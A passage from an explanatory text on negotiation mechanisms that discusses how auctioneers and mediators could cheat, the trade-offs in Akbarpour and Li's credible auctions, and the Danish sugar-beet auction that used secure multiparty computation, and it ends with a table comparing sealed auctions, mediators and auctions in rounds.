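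A centre that keeps the VCG payments can cheat in the same way. In the three-clause example, it could tell party 1 that party 2 valued BC at 8 instead of 3. ABC would still appear to have the highest total, at 9 to BC's 7, but party 1's payment would rise from 2 to 6, leaving it with 1 point instead of 5. The centre could prove its honesty by publishing all the reports, but the parties would lose their privacy.

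Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would notice. They studied auctions of a single item that maximise the seller's expected revenue. Under standard assumptions, they proved that no such auction can be sealed, credible and make honesty a dominant strategy all at once. It can have any two of these properties:

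| Auction | Sealed | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | yes | yes | no |
| Winner pays its own bid | yes | no | yes |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | no | yes | yes |

If the second-to-last bidder in a rising-price auction drops out at 8 and the last would stop at 10, the auctioneer could invent a rival to push the price up. But it doesn't know the last bidder's limit, so it might lose the sale. If the seller has already set the best minimum price, this risk outweighs the expected gain. When winners pay their own bids, they know exactly what they owe, which may be one reason governments so often use this rule when they buy through sealed auctions. The theorem doesn't cover packages or contracts, but it shows an advantage of rounds that is unrelated to saving effort.

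Mediators can abuse their position without lying. In the three-clause example, the order of proposals can decide whether the talks end at AB or AC. A mediator who favoured party 1 could choose the order that leads to AC, and anyone who checked the votes would find them correctly counted. The parties can prevent this by having the mediator choose proposals at random. Even a neutral rule may favour one side. AutoMed looks for contracts between the parties' latest offers, so, as Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge, it favours a party that refuses to compromise.

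A mediator who meets the parties separately can also misreport to each what the other has said. At Camp David, Sadat and Begin depended on Carter and his team to tell each of them what the other would accept. A dishonest mediator can hide a better contract from the parties, but each party can still read the final contract before signing it.

### Reports that nobody can read

Cryptography can remove much of the need to trust the centre with private information. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes a cryptographic auction held in January 2008, in which about 1,200 Danish farmers traded the right to grow sugar beet for Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. If Danisco had seen these bids, it could have learned how profitable beet was on each farm and used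 that in later contract negotiations.

Three computers therefore shared the work. One belonged to Danisco, one to the growers' association and one to the researchers. Each received only part of every bid, and the parts looked like random numbers. In a simplified version, a farmer who wants 70 tonnes could split the bid into 512, 291 and −733, which add up to 70. Another farmer could split a bid for 40 tonnes into −105, 620 and −475. Each computer adds the two parts it has received:

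| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer 1 | 512 | 291 | −733 | 70 |
| Farmer 2 | −105 | 620 | −475 | 40 |
| Total | 407 | 911 | −1,208 | 110 |

Combining the computers' totals shows that the farmers want 110 tonnes altogether, but not how much each wants. The real system used a more elaborate method to find the price at which supply met demand without revealing the individual bids. The calculation took about half an hour, and rights to about 25,000 tonnes changed hands.

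This weakens the privacy argument for negotiating in rounds. If a centre can compute the result without reading the reports, a party can submit its full preferences and reveal no more than the outcome does. A mediator that accumulates readable answers may learn far more. Mediators can use the same kind of cryptography, as in Fujita's protocol. In both designs, the parties have to trust the computers' operators not to combine their parts to reconstruct the reports.

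The Danish auction was also much simpler than a negotiation over linked clauses. It involved a single good, so the computers only had to add up quantities and find one price. Choosing among packages or contracts can be hard even when the reports are readable, and computing on hidden numbers is much slower. Cryptography doesn't help parties find out what they want. So where secure computation is practical, the stronger argument for rounds is that they can save the parties from evaluating contracts that don't matter.

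### What the parties need to provide

| | Sealed auction | Mediator | Auction in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of own preferences | A value for every contract, or a formula that gives one | Often just which of two contracts is better; some methods need values or links between issues | The best bundle at each set of prices |
| Time | Long preparation, then one report | Anything from a few answers to hundreds of votes | New calculations in every round |
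| Candour | VCG payments make honesty the best strategy | Lying can pay, because there are usually no payments to prevent it | With VCG payments, honesty is best if the others are honest |
| Trust | The centre keeps reports private and calculates payments correctly | The mediator reports answers faithfully and doesn't steer the talks | The auctioneer doesn't invent rival bids or leak demands |
| Money | Needed for payments that reward honesty | Usually not needed | Needed to pay the prices |
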